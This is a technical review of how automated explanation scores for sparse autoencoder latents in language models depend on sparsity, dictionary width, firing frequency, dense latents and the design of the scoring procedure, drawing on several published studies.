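An empty explanation, which predicts that the latent fires on every token, has an F1 of 0.002 for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, 0.40 for one that fires on 25%, and 0.95 for one that fires on 90%. The latent that fires on 90% of tokens might have an activation of 0.1 on most of them and 10 on a few. A useful explanation would identify what distinguishes those few, but on/off scoring gives no credit for that. Scoring by correlation with the real activations, as in simulation, would give no credit to a constant prediction.

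Gao and colleagues also tried a measure that takes the size of activations into account. The patterns give each latent a simulated value $s$ on each token. The researchers multiply it by a constant $c$, chosen to bring it as close as possible to the real activation $a$ on average. Minimising $\mathbb{E}[(a - cs)^2]$ gives

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

The decoder then turns the simulated latents into an activation vector, which replaces the real one inside GPT-2 small. The better the model predicts text after this replacement, the more of its behaviour the explanations capture. SAEs with more latents and fewer active at a time also did better on this measure.

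This is stronger evidence for a low $k$ than the precision and recall scores are. With fewer active latents, even a perfect simulation would usually give a less accurate reconstruction, so the sparser SAEs start at a disadvantage. They still preserved more of the model's performance, presumably because the patterns predicted their latents more accurately.

However, Neuron to Graph can express only simple token patterns, so a latent for sarcasm would score badly even if it were coherent. The result may therefore mean that a low $k$ favours latents tied to particular words, which are not necessarily easier for a person to understand. A larger $k$ was better on another measure, up to a point, because removing a single latent affected a smaller share of the model's possible next tokens.

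### Equal L0 or equal loss

The result of comparing two SAE training methods can depend on what researchers hold equal. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison twice on GPT-2 small, holding a different quantity equal each time.

Their alternative to standard training passes the SAE's output through the rest of the language model and trains the SAE to keep the final predictions close to the originals. The version they scored also keeps the activations at later layers close. Such an SAE can leave out parts of the activation that hardly affect the output, so it needs about half as many active latents as a standard SAE for a similar drop in prediction quality.

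They scored about 200 latents per SAE by simulation. GPT-4 Turbo described each latent from five passages with its strongest activations, and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted its activations on 20 passages that also activated it strongly. In the table, a positive difference means the end-to-end SAE scored higher.

| Layer | Pair matched on | L0, standard | L0, end-to-end | Score difference (95% interval) |
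|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | L0 | 18 | 18 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| 6 | L0 | 43 | 37 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |
| 10 | L0 | 75 | 70 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |
| 2 | Prediction loss | 74 | 36 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | Prediction loss | 69 | 37 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | Prediction loss | 163 | 70 | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

The end-to-end SAEs scored higher at layers 2 and 6 when compared at equal loss, but the training method made no detectable difference at equal L0. These results are compatible because end-to-end training allows a lower L0 for the same loss, and the lower L0 could be what raises the scores. The equal-loss comparison is the relevant one for someone who needs a certain level of performance, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know whether end-to-end training itself makes latents more coherent.

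The table also allows a comparison between standard SAEs at layers 6 and 10. Both pairs at each layer include the same end-to-end SAE, so subtracting one pair's score difference from the other's gives the difference between the two standard SAEs. At layer 6, the standard SAE with an L0 of 43 scored about 0.11 higher than the one with an L0 of 69, which is a large gain. At layer 10, the one with an L0 of 75 scored about 0.01 lower than the one with an L0 of 163, which is no real difference even though its L0 was less than half as high.

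Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2024), a set of preliminary results, also leaves the effect of L0 unresolved. The researchers developed two tests in which the judge sees examples of text that activates a latent, rather than a written description of the latent.

The contrastive evaluation measures how often a common problem occurs. A latent that looks like a "flower" latent, for example, may fire on a description of one flower but not another. For each concept on a list ranging from photosynthesis to planned obsolescence, Claude wrote two sentences that were as similar as possible, except that only one involved the concept. The judge then saw examples for a latent that fired on only one of the two sentences, and had to pick which one.

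In the sort evaluation, the judge sees examples for two latents and another passage, then decides which latent the passage activates. The two latents can be a random pair, but the researchers also wanted to know whether a judge could distinguish closely related latents that fire in different contexts. Random guessing scores 50% on both evaluations.

Anthropic used them to compare six SAE designs on a medium-sized language model, with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. For each design, Anthropic varied the sparsity penalty while keeping the width and amount of training data fixed, then plotted the scores against reconstruction error. The newer designs did better than the standard one and about as well as each other.

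This comparison doesn't isolate L0. The newer designs typically need fewer active latents to reach a given reconstruction error, so their advantage could come from a lower L0, as in the equal-loss pairs of Braun and colleagues. Anthropic also kept the evaluations that improved along with the training loss, which combines reconstruction error with the sparsity penalty, because its researchers already believed that a lower loss meant better latents. This is a reasonable way to find a sensitive test, but it makes the test less independent evidence that sparser codes are easier to interpret.

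### Why a sparser code might be easier to describe

One possible reason is that a sparser code has fewer weak activations. If many latents can be active at once, a latent may fire weakly on text that has little to do with its main theme, because adding a little of its direction reduces reconstruction error. Under a strict limit on the number of active latents, it fires only where it reduces the error a lot, and those passages are more likely to have something in common.

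At the same width and a similar L0, Neuron to Graph explanations had more than 1.5 times as much recall for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs, with only slightly lower precision. This shows that explanation scores depend on how an SAE chooses its active latents as well as on L0. Gao and colleagues suggest that TopK raises recall because it sets small activations to zero.

A smaller $k$ may also produce directions that better match recognisable concepts. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and as $k$ approaches that number, reconstruction becomes trivial, so training puts little pressure on the directions to match such concepts. The choice of directions matters more when $k$ is smaller, although too small a value may force several concepts into one latent.

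Alternatively, the benefit may come entirely from frequency, if rarer latents are easier to explain for some other reason. The equal-loss pairs from Braun and colleagues allow a partial test, because their SAEs ended training with different numbers of live latents. Dividing each L0 by the number of latents that fired at least once in 500,000 tokens gives the mean firing frequency of the live latents.

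| Layer | L0, standard and end-to-end | Mean frequency, standard and end-to-end | Score advantage of end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74 and 36 | 0.18% and 0.20% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 69 and 37 | 0.27% and 0.25% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 163 and 70 | 0.49% and 0.28% | 0.02 |

At layer 2, the end-to-end SAE's latents fire slightly more often on average but score higher. At layer 6, the frequencies are nearly equal and the gap in scores is largest. At layer 10, the end-to-end latents fire much less often and have no clear advantage. A difference in mean frequency therefore can't account for these results. The training method is also an unlikely cause, because the two methods scored alike at equal L0.

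This is a small test, though, and a mean can hide large differences between individual latents. The scoring passages also all came from a latent's strongest activations. In detection, much of the test set is random text, where a rare latent seldom fires, so frequency could matter far more there. L0 doesn't explain the whole pattern, since layer 10 had the largest difference in L0 but the smallest difference in scores.

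SAEBench's SAEs would allow a larger test. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 40, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 160, and with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 640. The mean firing frequency is 0.98% in all three. If mean frequency alone determined explanation scores, the three SAEs should score about equally. If scores fell as width and L0 increased together, then either the additional active latents or the additional width would be lowering them in a way that mean frequency can't explain. The same comparison is possible at a mean frequency of 0.49%, with L0 values of 20, 80 and 320.

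Matching individual latents by firing frequency would be more precise still. SAEBench scores 1,000 latents per SAE, so a researcher could take a sparse SAE and a dense one of the same width and compare only their latents that fire on, say, 0.1% to 0.2% of tokens. If the sparse SAE still scored higher, firing frequency could not be the reason, although latents in this range might fire unusually rarely for the dense SAE and at an ordinary rate for the sparse one.

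A researcher could test whether weak activations are responsible by keeping a trained dictionary fixed and lowering only the number of latents active on each token. Gao and colleagues made this change to study reconstruction. If explanation scores still rose, better directions could not be the reason, because the directions would be the same. However, latents would be active less often, so the test set would need the same mix of active and inactive passages at every setting.

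Anthropic's contrastive evaluation is another check, because one version gives more weight to strong activations. If SAEs with a high L0 scored lower than those with a low L0 in the unweighted version but about the same in the weighted one, weak activations would be the likely cause.

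## Why are latents that fire often hard to explain?

Within a single dictionary, latents that fire often tend to get lower explanation scores than latents that fire rarely, probably for more than one reason. Some dense latents appear to mix several signals. Others track something a short passage doesn't reveal, such as the distance from the start of the text. Still others are easier to understand as an influence on the model's next word than as a response to earlier words. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they examined in Gemma 2 2B.

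### Scores by frequency

In a 2025 update on negative results for SAEs, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind grouped the latents of each SAE by firing frequency and averaged the explanation scores in each group. Scores fell as frequency rose, whatever the SAE's L0. The SAEs were JumpReLU models with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

Their score is a coarser version of simulation scoring. For each passage, the judge uses the description to estimate the latent's highest activation, and the score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the real values. Giving every passage the same estimate gets no credit, so a latent can't score well just by being active almost all the time, as the densest latents in GPT-2 small did under on/off scoring. A latent's frequency also affects which passages are in the test set, so part of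 the decline may come from the scoring itself.

A year earlier, in the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that latents firing on more than 10% of tokens tended to be less interpretable, although this tendency was weaker in sparser SAEs. Yet when five people rated 405 latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, the three designs received similar ratings, even though Gated SAEs have fewer of these high-frequency latents. Automated scoring of 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs also showed only small differences between the designs.

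These results are compatible because a random sample of 1,000 latents from these SAEs would contain fewer than one such latent on average.

Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting each latent's score $s_i$ by its firing frequency $p_i$. Because the frequencies add up to L0, the weighted average is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{1}{L_0}\sum_i p_i s_i$$

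In the earlier example, an SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, and 100 of the latents each fire on 20% of tokens. If those 100 score 0.2 and all the others score 0.8, the ordinary average is 0.796, which almost completely hides the low scores. The average weighted by firing frequency is 0.65, because the 100 dense latents make up a quarter of all firings.

By the same arithmetic, dense latents can explain only a small part of the effect of width. Removing all 100 would raise the ordinary average by only 0.004, far less than the gains of 0.03 and 0.04 between the narrower and wider SAEs of Gemma 2 9B. If frequency explains those gains, scores must also fall as frequency rises among latents well below the 10% cutoff.

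### Frequency or share of activation?

A latent that fires often may also contribute a large share of the total activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call this share "dominance". For each input, they divide a latent's activation by the sum of all latents' activations, then average over inputs. The SAEs they examined had thousands of latents, and the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input.

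One scoring method avoids some of the problems that frequency causes. The judge sees three inputs, one from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range, and must use the latent's description to rank them by activation. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest.

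This gap is small and depends on the SAE design. The most dominant quarter trailed the rest by 5.9 percentage points in BatchTopK SAEs and 5.1 in TopK SAEs, but scored slightly higher in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Zhang and Wang suggest that the high L0 of their Gated and JumpReLU SAEs could explain the exception.

The average gap persisted among latents with similar firing frequencies. So a latent's share of activation seems to matter in addition to how often it fires, and may explain some of the apparent effect of frequency.

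### A case from a protein model

Frequent latents were also hard to interpret in the protein model Boltz-1. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* describes an early attempt to compare latents that reappear when an SAE is retrained with latents that don't. The researchers matched the two groups on frequency, which put both in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. They found no difference between the groups and moved to a lower band.

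This SAE is unusually dense. Of its 2,048 latents, 256 are active at each position, so the average latent fires on 12.5% of positions, above the 10% cutoff for dense latents common in language-model research. Even in the lower-frequency band, only 17 of 141 latents reached the study's threshold of 0.5 on intruder detection, so high frequency can't be the only reason this SAE's latents are hard to interpret.

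The judge may also have favoured rare latents. It relied heavily on whether the marked positions held the same amino acid, and a simple rule based only on this was slightly more accurate than the judge (36.3% against 34.3%). Even the most common amino acid makes up only about a tenth of a typical protein, so a latent that fires on a quarter of positions must cover several amino acids. Such a judge would rate this latent as incoherent even if it tracked a real structural property.

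### Do dense latents come from the model or from training?

Dense latents could be a by-product of SAE training, in which case there might be nothing in them to explain. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, counting a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens.

1. They trained a TopK SAE and found the directions of its dense latents.
2. They removed everything along those directions from the model's activations.
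3. They trained a new SAE on what remained.
4. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the directions of an equal number of latents that were not dense.

The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents stabilized early in training, so longer training didn't remove them.

So dense latents depend on particular directions in the model's activations, but the test doesn't show that each latent represents something meaningful. The control matched only the number of latents removed, and the dense directions probably carried much more of the activations' total variation than the directions removed in the control.

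Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can fall on either side of a reference point. Sun and colleagues measure this pairing for latent $i$ by comparing its encoder and decoder directions with those of every other latent $j$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\left[\cos\left(w_i^{\text{enc}}, w_j^{\text{enc}}\right)\cdot\cos\left(w_i^{\text{dec}}, w_j^{\text{dec}}\right)\right]$$

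Two exactly opposite latents have a cosine of −1 on both measures, so the product is 1. For most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens, the product was above 0.9. Being part of an opposite pair could itself make a latent harder to explain. A description such as "legal vocabulary" names a category, but the latent may only indicate that some continuous quantity is above a certain level.

Sun and colleagues then looked for signals that dense latents might carry and found six classes.

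| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context-binding | A topic in the current text, which differs between texts | When steering changes the topic, over 75% of changes go the intended way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder vector's length lies in those directions |
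| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

Among dense latents, position and word-type latents are prominent in the early layers, context-binding latents in the middle, and alphabet and nullspace latents near the output. Sun and colleagues also varied L0 and width at layer 12 for the PCA class. Neither change removed the PCA latents or added many more, so at least some dense latents seem to persist whatever the dictionary's width and sparsity.

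### Several signals in one latent

Training an SAE to be sparse favors separate latents for rare concepts. If only one of two rare concepts is present, a dictionary with a separate latent for each needs one active latent, while a dictionary whose two latents each mix both concepts needs two.

This advantage disappears for signals that are always present. If two signals occur on every token, the SAE needs two active latents whether each tracks one signal or both track mixtures. Training can produce either arrangement. A mixture of, say, sentence position and word type would be very hard to describe.

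If this account is right, SAEs trained from different random starting points should find the same dense signals overall but divide them differently among latents. The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the frequent latents spanned much the same space across starting points, although the individual latents differed.

Sun and colleagues also had trouble separating latents that track sentences from those that track paragraphs. They suggest that some may track both, though full stops and line breaks also tend to occur together in ordinary text.

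Dense latents could instead combine many rare concepts, like the polysemantic neurons that SAEs were meant to replace. Zhang and Wang tested something close to this on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and needed no judge. In 210 small SAEs, the most dominant latents were less likely than the others to fire within a single concept. This is good evidence that mixing happens, but the test measured dominance rather than frequency, and real language models may differ from the artificial data. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents in Gemma 2 2B are noisy combinations of rare concepts, and they consider it an open problem to distinguish these from truly dense signals.

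### Signals that short passages do not show

Position latents are the clearest example of latents that track a simple signal an explainer could miss. To find them, Sun and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They compared the activation along each dense latent's direction with each token's distance from the start of the text, the last line break and the last full stop.

An explainer in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline would be unlikely to find the first of these signals. It receives 32-token passages, and a passage from the middle of a 1,024-token text looks much like one from the end. The passages would share no theme, even though "fires late in the text" would describe the latent well.

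Sentence position is easier to see, because many short passages include a full stop. Paragraph position is somewhere in between. One paragraph latent ignored line breaks that the researchers inserted, so it seems to respond to real changes of paragraph and not just to formatting. Adding each token's position in the full text to the explainer's and judge's prompts would directly test whether missing information is the problem. If it is, scores should rise for position latents and stay about the same for the others.

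Context-binding latents need more context for another reason. Each stays active over long stretches of text, but its apparent topic depends on the text. Given five examples from the same text, an explainer described one such latent as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. Given examples from other single texts, it described the same latent as references to a book series or to trauma in children. Examples from a mix of texts led to vague descriptions, such as lists of related items.

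An explainer can find a specific theme in almost any set of examples from one text, so these descriptions alone prove little. Sun and colleagues therefore tested whether the latents influence what the model writes:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of text and noted the phrases on which each latent of an opposite pair fired.
2. They let the model continue the text normally, then again while steering it towards each latent in turn.
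3. A judge model decided which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or answered "unclear".

For several pairs in the middle layers, steering reliably moved the continuation towards the topic that the latent had marked in that text. For the 11 best pairs, the judge answered "unclear" in at most 5% of cases, compared with 53% to 80% when it compared the continuations with phrases from other texts.

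On this evidence, such a latent may track whichever topic is current. It would score very poorly under standard scoring, because a single description has to fit passages drawn from many texts. However, the 11 pairs were the most successful ones, and Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents represent an abstract property that is hard to name.

Meaningful-word latents don't fit this account, because word type is easy to see in a short passage. They also may not be especially hard to explain. For many dense latents in the early layers, word type predicted firing with an AUC of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no prediction means 80% accuracy on an equal mix of active and inactive tokens. A typical description of a Gemma 2 9B latent scores about the same on fuzzing, although the two tests are not identical.

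### Latents that make sense by their effect on output

A latent's description normally identifies which text makes it fire. But many latents in the last layers of a language model help determine the next token, and the texts that lead to a given prediction may have little in common.

Alphabet latents, which mainly affect tokens beginning with a particular letter, are an example. To see which tokens each latent promotes or suppresses, Sun and colleagues multiplied its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. One latent at layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. A word beginning with R can follow a sentence about rain or a line of code, so an explainer that sees only the preceding text may find no pattern.

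The same layer has narrower latents for longer prefixes, such as one for tokens beginning with "br" that fires on only 0.6% of tokens. In all, 114 latents met the test for this class, and 21 of them were dense, making up 20% of the layer's dense latents.

Nullspace latents account for another 40%. They lie largely in directions that the final matrix maps to nearly zero, so they do little to raise one token's score over another's. They can still affect the model's confidence, because Gemma 2 rescales its activation vector to a standard length before computing token scores. A large component in one of these directions takes up part of that length and shrinks the other components, which makes the token scores more even and the prediction less certain.

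Sun and colleagues checked this by removing the directions of one pair of these latents, which made the model's predictions more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed, as one would expect if the model uses the pair to control its confidence. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on confidence, so this explanation doesn't apply to all of them.

Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring is a way to score descriptions of such effects. They steer the model with a latent and compare the result with text the model writes normally. A judge model then measures how much more probable the description $e$ becomes after reading the steered text:

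$$\text{intervention score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log P(e \mid \text{steered text}) - \log P(e \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

Steering the R latent should produce more words that begin with R and so make a description of that effect more probable. A description unrelated to the change should score about zero.

Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so latents whose inputs are hard to describe tend, if anything, to have effects that are slightly easier to describe. A low fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence that a latent is meaningless. But the correlation covers latents in general, so it doesn't show that dense latents do well on intervention scoring. Testing that would require comparing intervention scores between latents that fire at different frequencies. Nullspace latents might do badly on both measures, because a change in a model's confidence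 is hard to recognise from the text it writes.

### How training affects the number of dense latents

The number of dense latents varies with the SAE design. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents firing on over 10% of tokens in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated ones, though the share fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs. At an L0 of about 70, the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had a small, separate group of very frequent latents. Gated SAEs lacked that group but had more latents firing on between 1% and 10% of tokens.

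The training penalties may explain this. JumpReLU SAEs add a fixed penalty each time a latent fires, however strongly, so one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds the same penalty as 500 that each fire on 0.1%. TopK SAEs also control only the total number of active latents. Gated SAEs use an L1 penalty, which grows with activation strength, so a latent that is strongly active on most tokens is heavily penalized. In the online discussion *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, one of the developers of JumpReLU SAEs guessed that an L1 penalty would also remove the very frequent latents from JumpReLU SAEs, but the team had not checked.

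Smith and colleagues instead added a term that grows with the square of the firing frequency. One can write the combined penalty, averaged over text, as

$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With $p_0$ at 10%, a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens costs only 1% more than before, while one that fires on 50% costs six times as much. They kept the ordinary term because a purely quadratic penalty charges too little for rare latents and pushes all frequencies towards the average.

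The new penalty largely eliminated very frequent latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than in standard JumpReLU SAEs but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had worried in 2024 that JumpReLU SAEs might lose their advantage over Gated SAEs if very frequent latents were removed, but this experiment suggests that they can keep it.

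The new penalty's effect on explanation scores depends on how the scores are averaged. In the unweighted average, the penalty had no clear benefit, and both kinds of JumpReLU SAE scored slightly below Gated and TopK SAEs. When scores were weighted by latent frequency, SAEs with the new penalty tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU SAEs, though Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. Weighted scores in the other designs generally fell as L0 rose, but with the new penalty they began to rise again at high L0. Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

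Higher weighted scores don't necessarily mean that the SAE represents the model better. Suppose the SAE replaces a latent that fires on 50% of tokens with five that each fire on a different 10%. L0 stays the same, and so does the standard penalty. With $p_0$ at 10%, however, the new penalty falls from $3\lambda$ to $\lambda$. Training therefore favors the split even if it divides one meaningful signal into arbitrary pieces.

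In the comments on the update, another reader raised a similar objection, suggesting that frequent latents might together span a multidimensional signal and that splitting them could raise scores while moving the SAE further from what the model represents. The researchers replied that this was plausible and that they were offering the penalty as an idea for others to develop. They had already warned that the penalty might only turn one uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones, and that the same might be happening in Gated SAEs.

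Such splits should produce latents that have similar decoder directions but fire on different tokens. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding and found an example in a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired together only seven times, out of 316 firings for the first and 57 for the second. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model has nearly the same effect on its output. Counting such pairs with and without the frequency penalty would show whether the penalty removes dense signals or only splits them.

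## How much of the effect comes from the scoring procedure?

The scoring procedure could produce a large part of the trends in SAEBench. It is less likely to have caused the gain from width that Paulo and colleagues measured, although there is some doubt because their tests lacked rare latents. A separate problem, shown by experiments with random SAEs and random language models, is that latents can score well even when the language model has learned nothing.

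### Random passages that activate the latent

Ten of the 14 passages in each of Karvonen and colleagues' test sets are random. If none of those ten activates the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" would score 0.71, compared with 0.5 on a balanced test.

For a latent that fires often, however, many of the random passages will contain a firing. Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it stays off for all $T$ tokens of a passage is $(1-p)^T$, so the chance of at least one firing is

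$$w = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

Karvonen and colleagues report a context length of 128 tokens but not the length of the test passages. If the passages were 21 tokens long, as in Wang and colleagues' work, about 2% of random passages would activate a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, and 89% would activate one that fires on 10%.

Real firings cluster, which lowers the second figure considerably. A latent may stay active through a whole phrase, so its firings fall in fewer passages. Suppose firings come in runs with an average length of $r$ tokens. Runs must start as often as they end, so an inactive token has an active one after it with probability

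$$q = \frac{p}{r(1-p)}$$

and the chance that a passage contains a firing becomes

$$w = 1 - (1-p)(1-q)^{T-1}$$

With runs of five tokens, the share falls from 89% to 43% for the latent that fires on 10% of tokens. The table gives the scores of two judges that ignore the passages. These scores assume that a passage counts as active whenever the latent fires in it.

| Firing frequency | Pattern of firing | Random passages with a firing | Always "inactive" | Always "active" |
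|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Independent | 2% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | Runs of five | 0.5% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1% | Independent | 19% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 1% | Runs of five | 5% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 10% | Independent | 89% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10% | Runs of five | 43% | 0.41 | 0.59 |

A score of 0.75 is therefore only slightly better than always answering "inactive" for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, and worse than always answering "active" for one that fires independently on 10% of tokens.

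Scores also depend on the rule for labelling passages as active or inactive, which the SAEBench paper doesn't state. If all ten random passages counted as inactive, even a perfect description would score poorly on a dense latent. For example, if the latent fired independently on 10% of tokens, a judge that recognised every firing would be marked wrong on about nine of the ten random passages and score 0.36.

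### A trend with no change in the descriptions

These differences could produce a trend across width or L0 even if descriptions were equally good in every SAE. Suppose the judge correctly labels 60% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones in each SAE. An imbalance like this is plausible because Paulo and colleagues found that when descriptions were written from the strongest activations, the judge was better at ruling out inactive passages but missed more of the weak activations.

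If a share $w$ of the ten random passages contains a firing, the expected score is

$$\frac{0.6\,(4 + 10w) + 0.95 \times 10(1-w)}{14} = 0.85 - 0.25\,w$$

The table applies this to a latent that fires at the mean frequency for its SAE. Each row corresponds to two SAEs, one from a sweep over width at an L0 of 80 and one from a sweep over L0 at a width of 16,384.

| Width, at L0 80 | L0, at width 16,384 | Mean firing frequency | Score, independent firing | Score, runs of five |
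|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 320 | 1.95% | 0.765 | 0.826 |
| 16,384 | 80 | 0.49% | 0.826 | 0.844 |
| 65,536 | 20 | 0.12% | 0.844 | 0.848 |

The score rises by 0.08 if firings are independent and by 0.02 if they come in runs of five. So making a dictionary wider or sparser could appear to improve its latents when it has only made them rarer. The true rise is probably closer to 0.02, because firings do cluster and most latents fire less often than the mean. The effect would reverse if the judge were better at recognising active passages than inactive ones.

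Researchers could remove this effect without running the judge again by averaging its accuracy on active passages with its accuracy on inactive ones. In the example, this balanced accuracy is 0.775 in every row. It would be noisy for individual latents, since a rare latent may have only four active passages and a dense one only a few inactive ones. An average over 1,000 latents would be much steadier.

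Paulo and colleagues use balanced test sets, so the mix of passages can't explain why their wider SAEs scored higher. Frequency could still affect these scores in other ways, for example because a random inactive passage seldom resembles the text that activates a rare latent.

### Latents too rare to score

A balanced test needs enough passages in which the latent is active, and wider dictionaries have more latents that fire too rarely to provide them. Paulo and colleagues state a minimum of 200 firings only for their intervention tests, but many latents below that minimum would probably be missing from their detection and fuzzing tests too. Latents with fewer than 200 firings make up about 30% of their wider SAEs and 10% of their narrower ones.

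Whether this matters depends on how well the missing latents would have scored. As a rough check, treat the published medians as averages over the latents that fired more than 200 times, and let $m$ be the average score of the rest at both widths. Over all latents, the wider SAEs' advantage on detection would be

$$(0.7 \times 0.74 + 0.3\,m) - (0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1\,m) = 0.2\,m - 0.112$$

The advantage disappears if $m$ is 0.56, barely above the score of a random SAE. On fuzzing, it disappears at about 0.63. If the missing latents scored higher than the others, as the trend with frequency might suggest, the published gap would be too small.

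Some evidence suggests that the missing latents are not especially hard to explain. When Paulo and colleagues switched to text closer to the SAEs' training data, the share of latents in the wider SAEs that fired 200 times or fewer fell from 30% to 15%, and the median detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.76. If the latents that became frequent enough to score were very hard to explain, the median would more likely have fallen. But the new text may also have made the other latents easier to explain.

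SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, has a similar limit because it collects activations from only 2 million tokens. A latent that fires once per million tokens would fire about twice in that sample, but the test needs four activating examples.

Some very rare latents may also be failures of training. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* described a separate cluster of latents that fired extremely rarely, most of which seemed uninterpretable. Leaving such latents out makes sense for measuring how well the useful part of a dictionary can be explained, but it is misleading for measuring how many useful latents a wider dictionary adds.

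Dead latents can't be scored, and they can make a dictionary look much wider than it is. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without measures to prevent it. If 90% of an SAE's 65,536 latents were dead, only about 6,550 would remain. A comparison by total latents would then rank that SAE as wider than a dictionary with 16,384 live latents, even though it has fewer live ones.

### Averages over latents and over firings

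The choice of average can also change how SAEs compare. The ordinary average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the dictionary. Smith and colleagues weight each latent by its frequency, so their average reflects the latents a researcher would encounter when reading a text, where dense latents appear often.

In the earlier example of an SAE with an L0 of 80, 100 dense latents account for a quarter of all firings. If the dense latents score 0.60 and the others 0.85, the average score is about 0.85 when each latent counts equally and about 0.79 when latents are weighted by how often they fire.

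If L0 then falls to 40 because the other latents fire less often, while the dense ones fire as often as before, the dense latents account for half of all firings. The average over firings drops to about 0.73, while the ordinary average remains 0.85. The average over firings therefore makes the sparser SAE look harder to explain, even though no latent's score has changed.

If a wider dictionary adds thousands of rare latents that score well but account for few firings, the unweighted average score across latents rises, while the average weighted by firings hardly changes. Reporting both averages would show whether the gain extends to the latents that fire most often.

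### Random dictionaries

A random SAE shows what score a dictionary can get without learning any directions. Paulo and colleagues built one with 131,072 random encoder directions, used the same directions for the decoder, and kept the 50 most active latents on each token. On average, each latent fires on 0.04% of tokens, which is within the range for the trained SAEs of the same width.

The random SAE's median fuzzing score of 0.55 is only slightly above chance, so width and sparsity alone account for little of the trained SAEs' 0.76. They could still account for much of the difference between the two widths, which is only 0.03. Paulo and colleagues report only one random SAE, at the larger width, so their results don't test this. If a random SAE with 16,000 latents scored 0.52, the random SAEs would show the same 0.03 gap as the trained ones. If it also scored 0.55, width and sparsity alone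 would not explain the gap.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a less extreme control. They trained SAEs normally except that they held one part at or near its random starting values. There were three versions:

1. In the Frozen Decoder version, the decoder directions never change.
2. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
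3. In the Frozen Encoder version, the encoder directions never change, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE. For the explanation scores, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE with an L0 of 160. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 of its most strongly activating passages, then judged 50 active and 50 inactive passages.

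A fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder version scored 0.88. Each SAE was trained only once, so the 0.02 difference may be partly noise. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high explanation score is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

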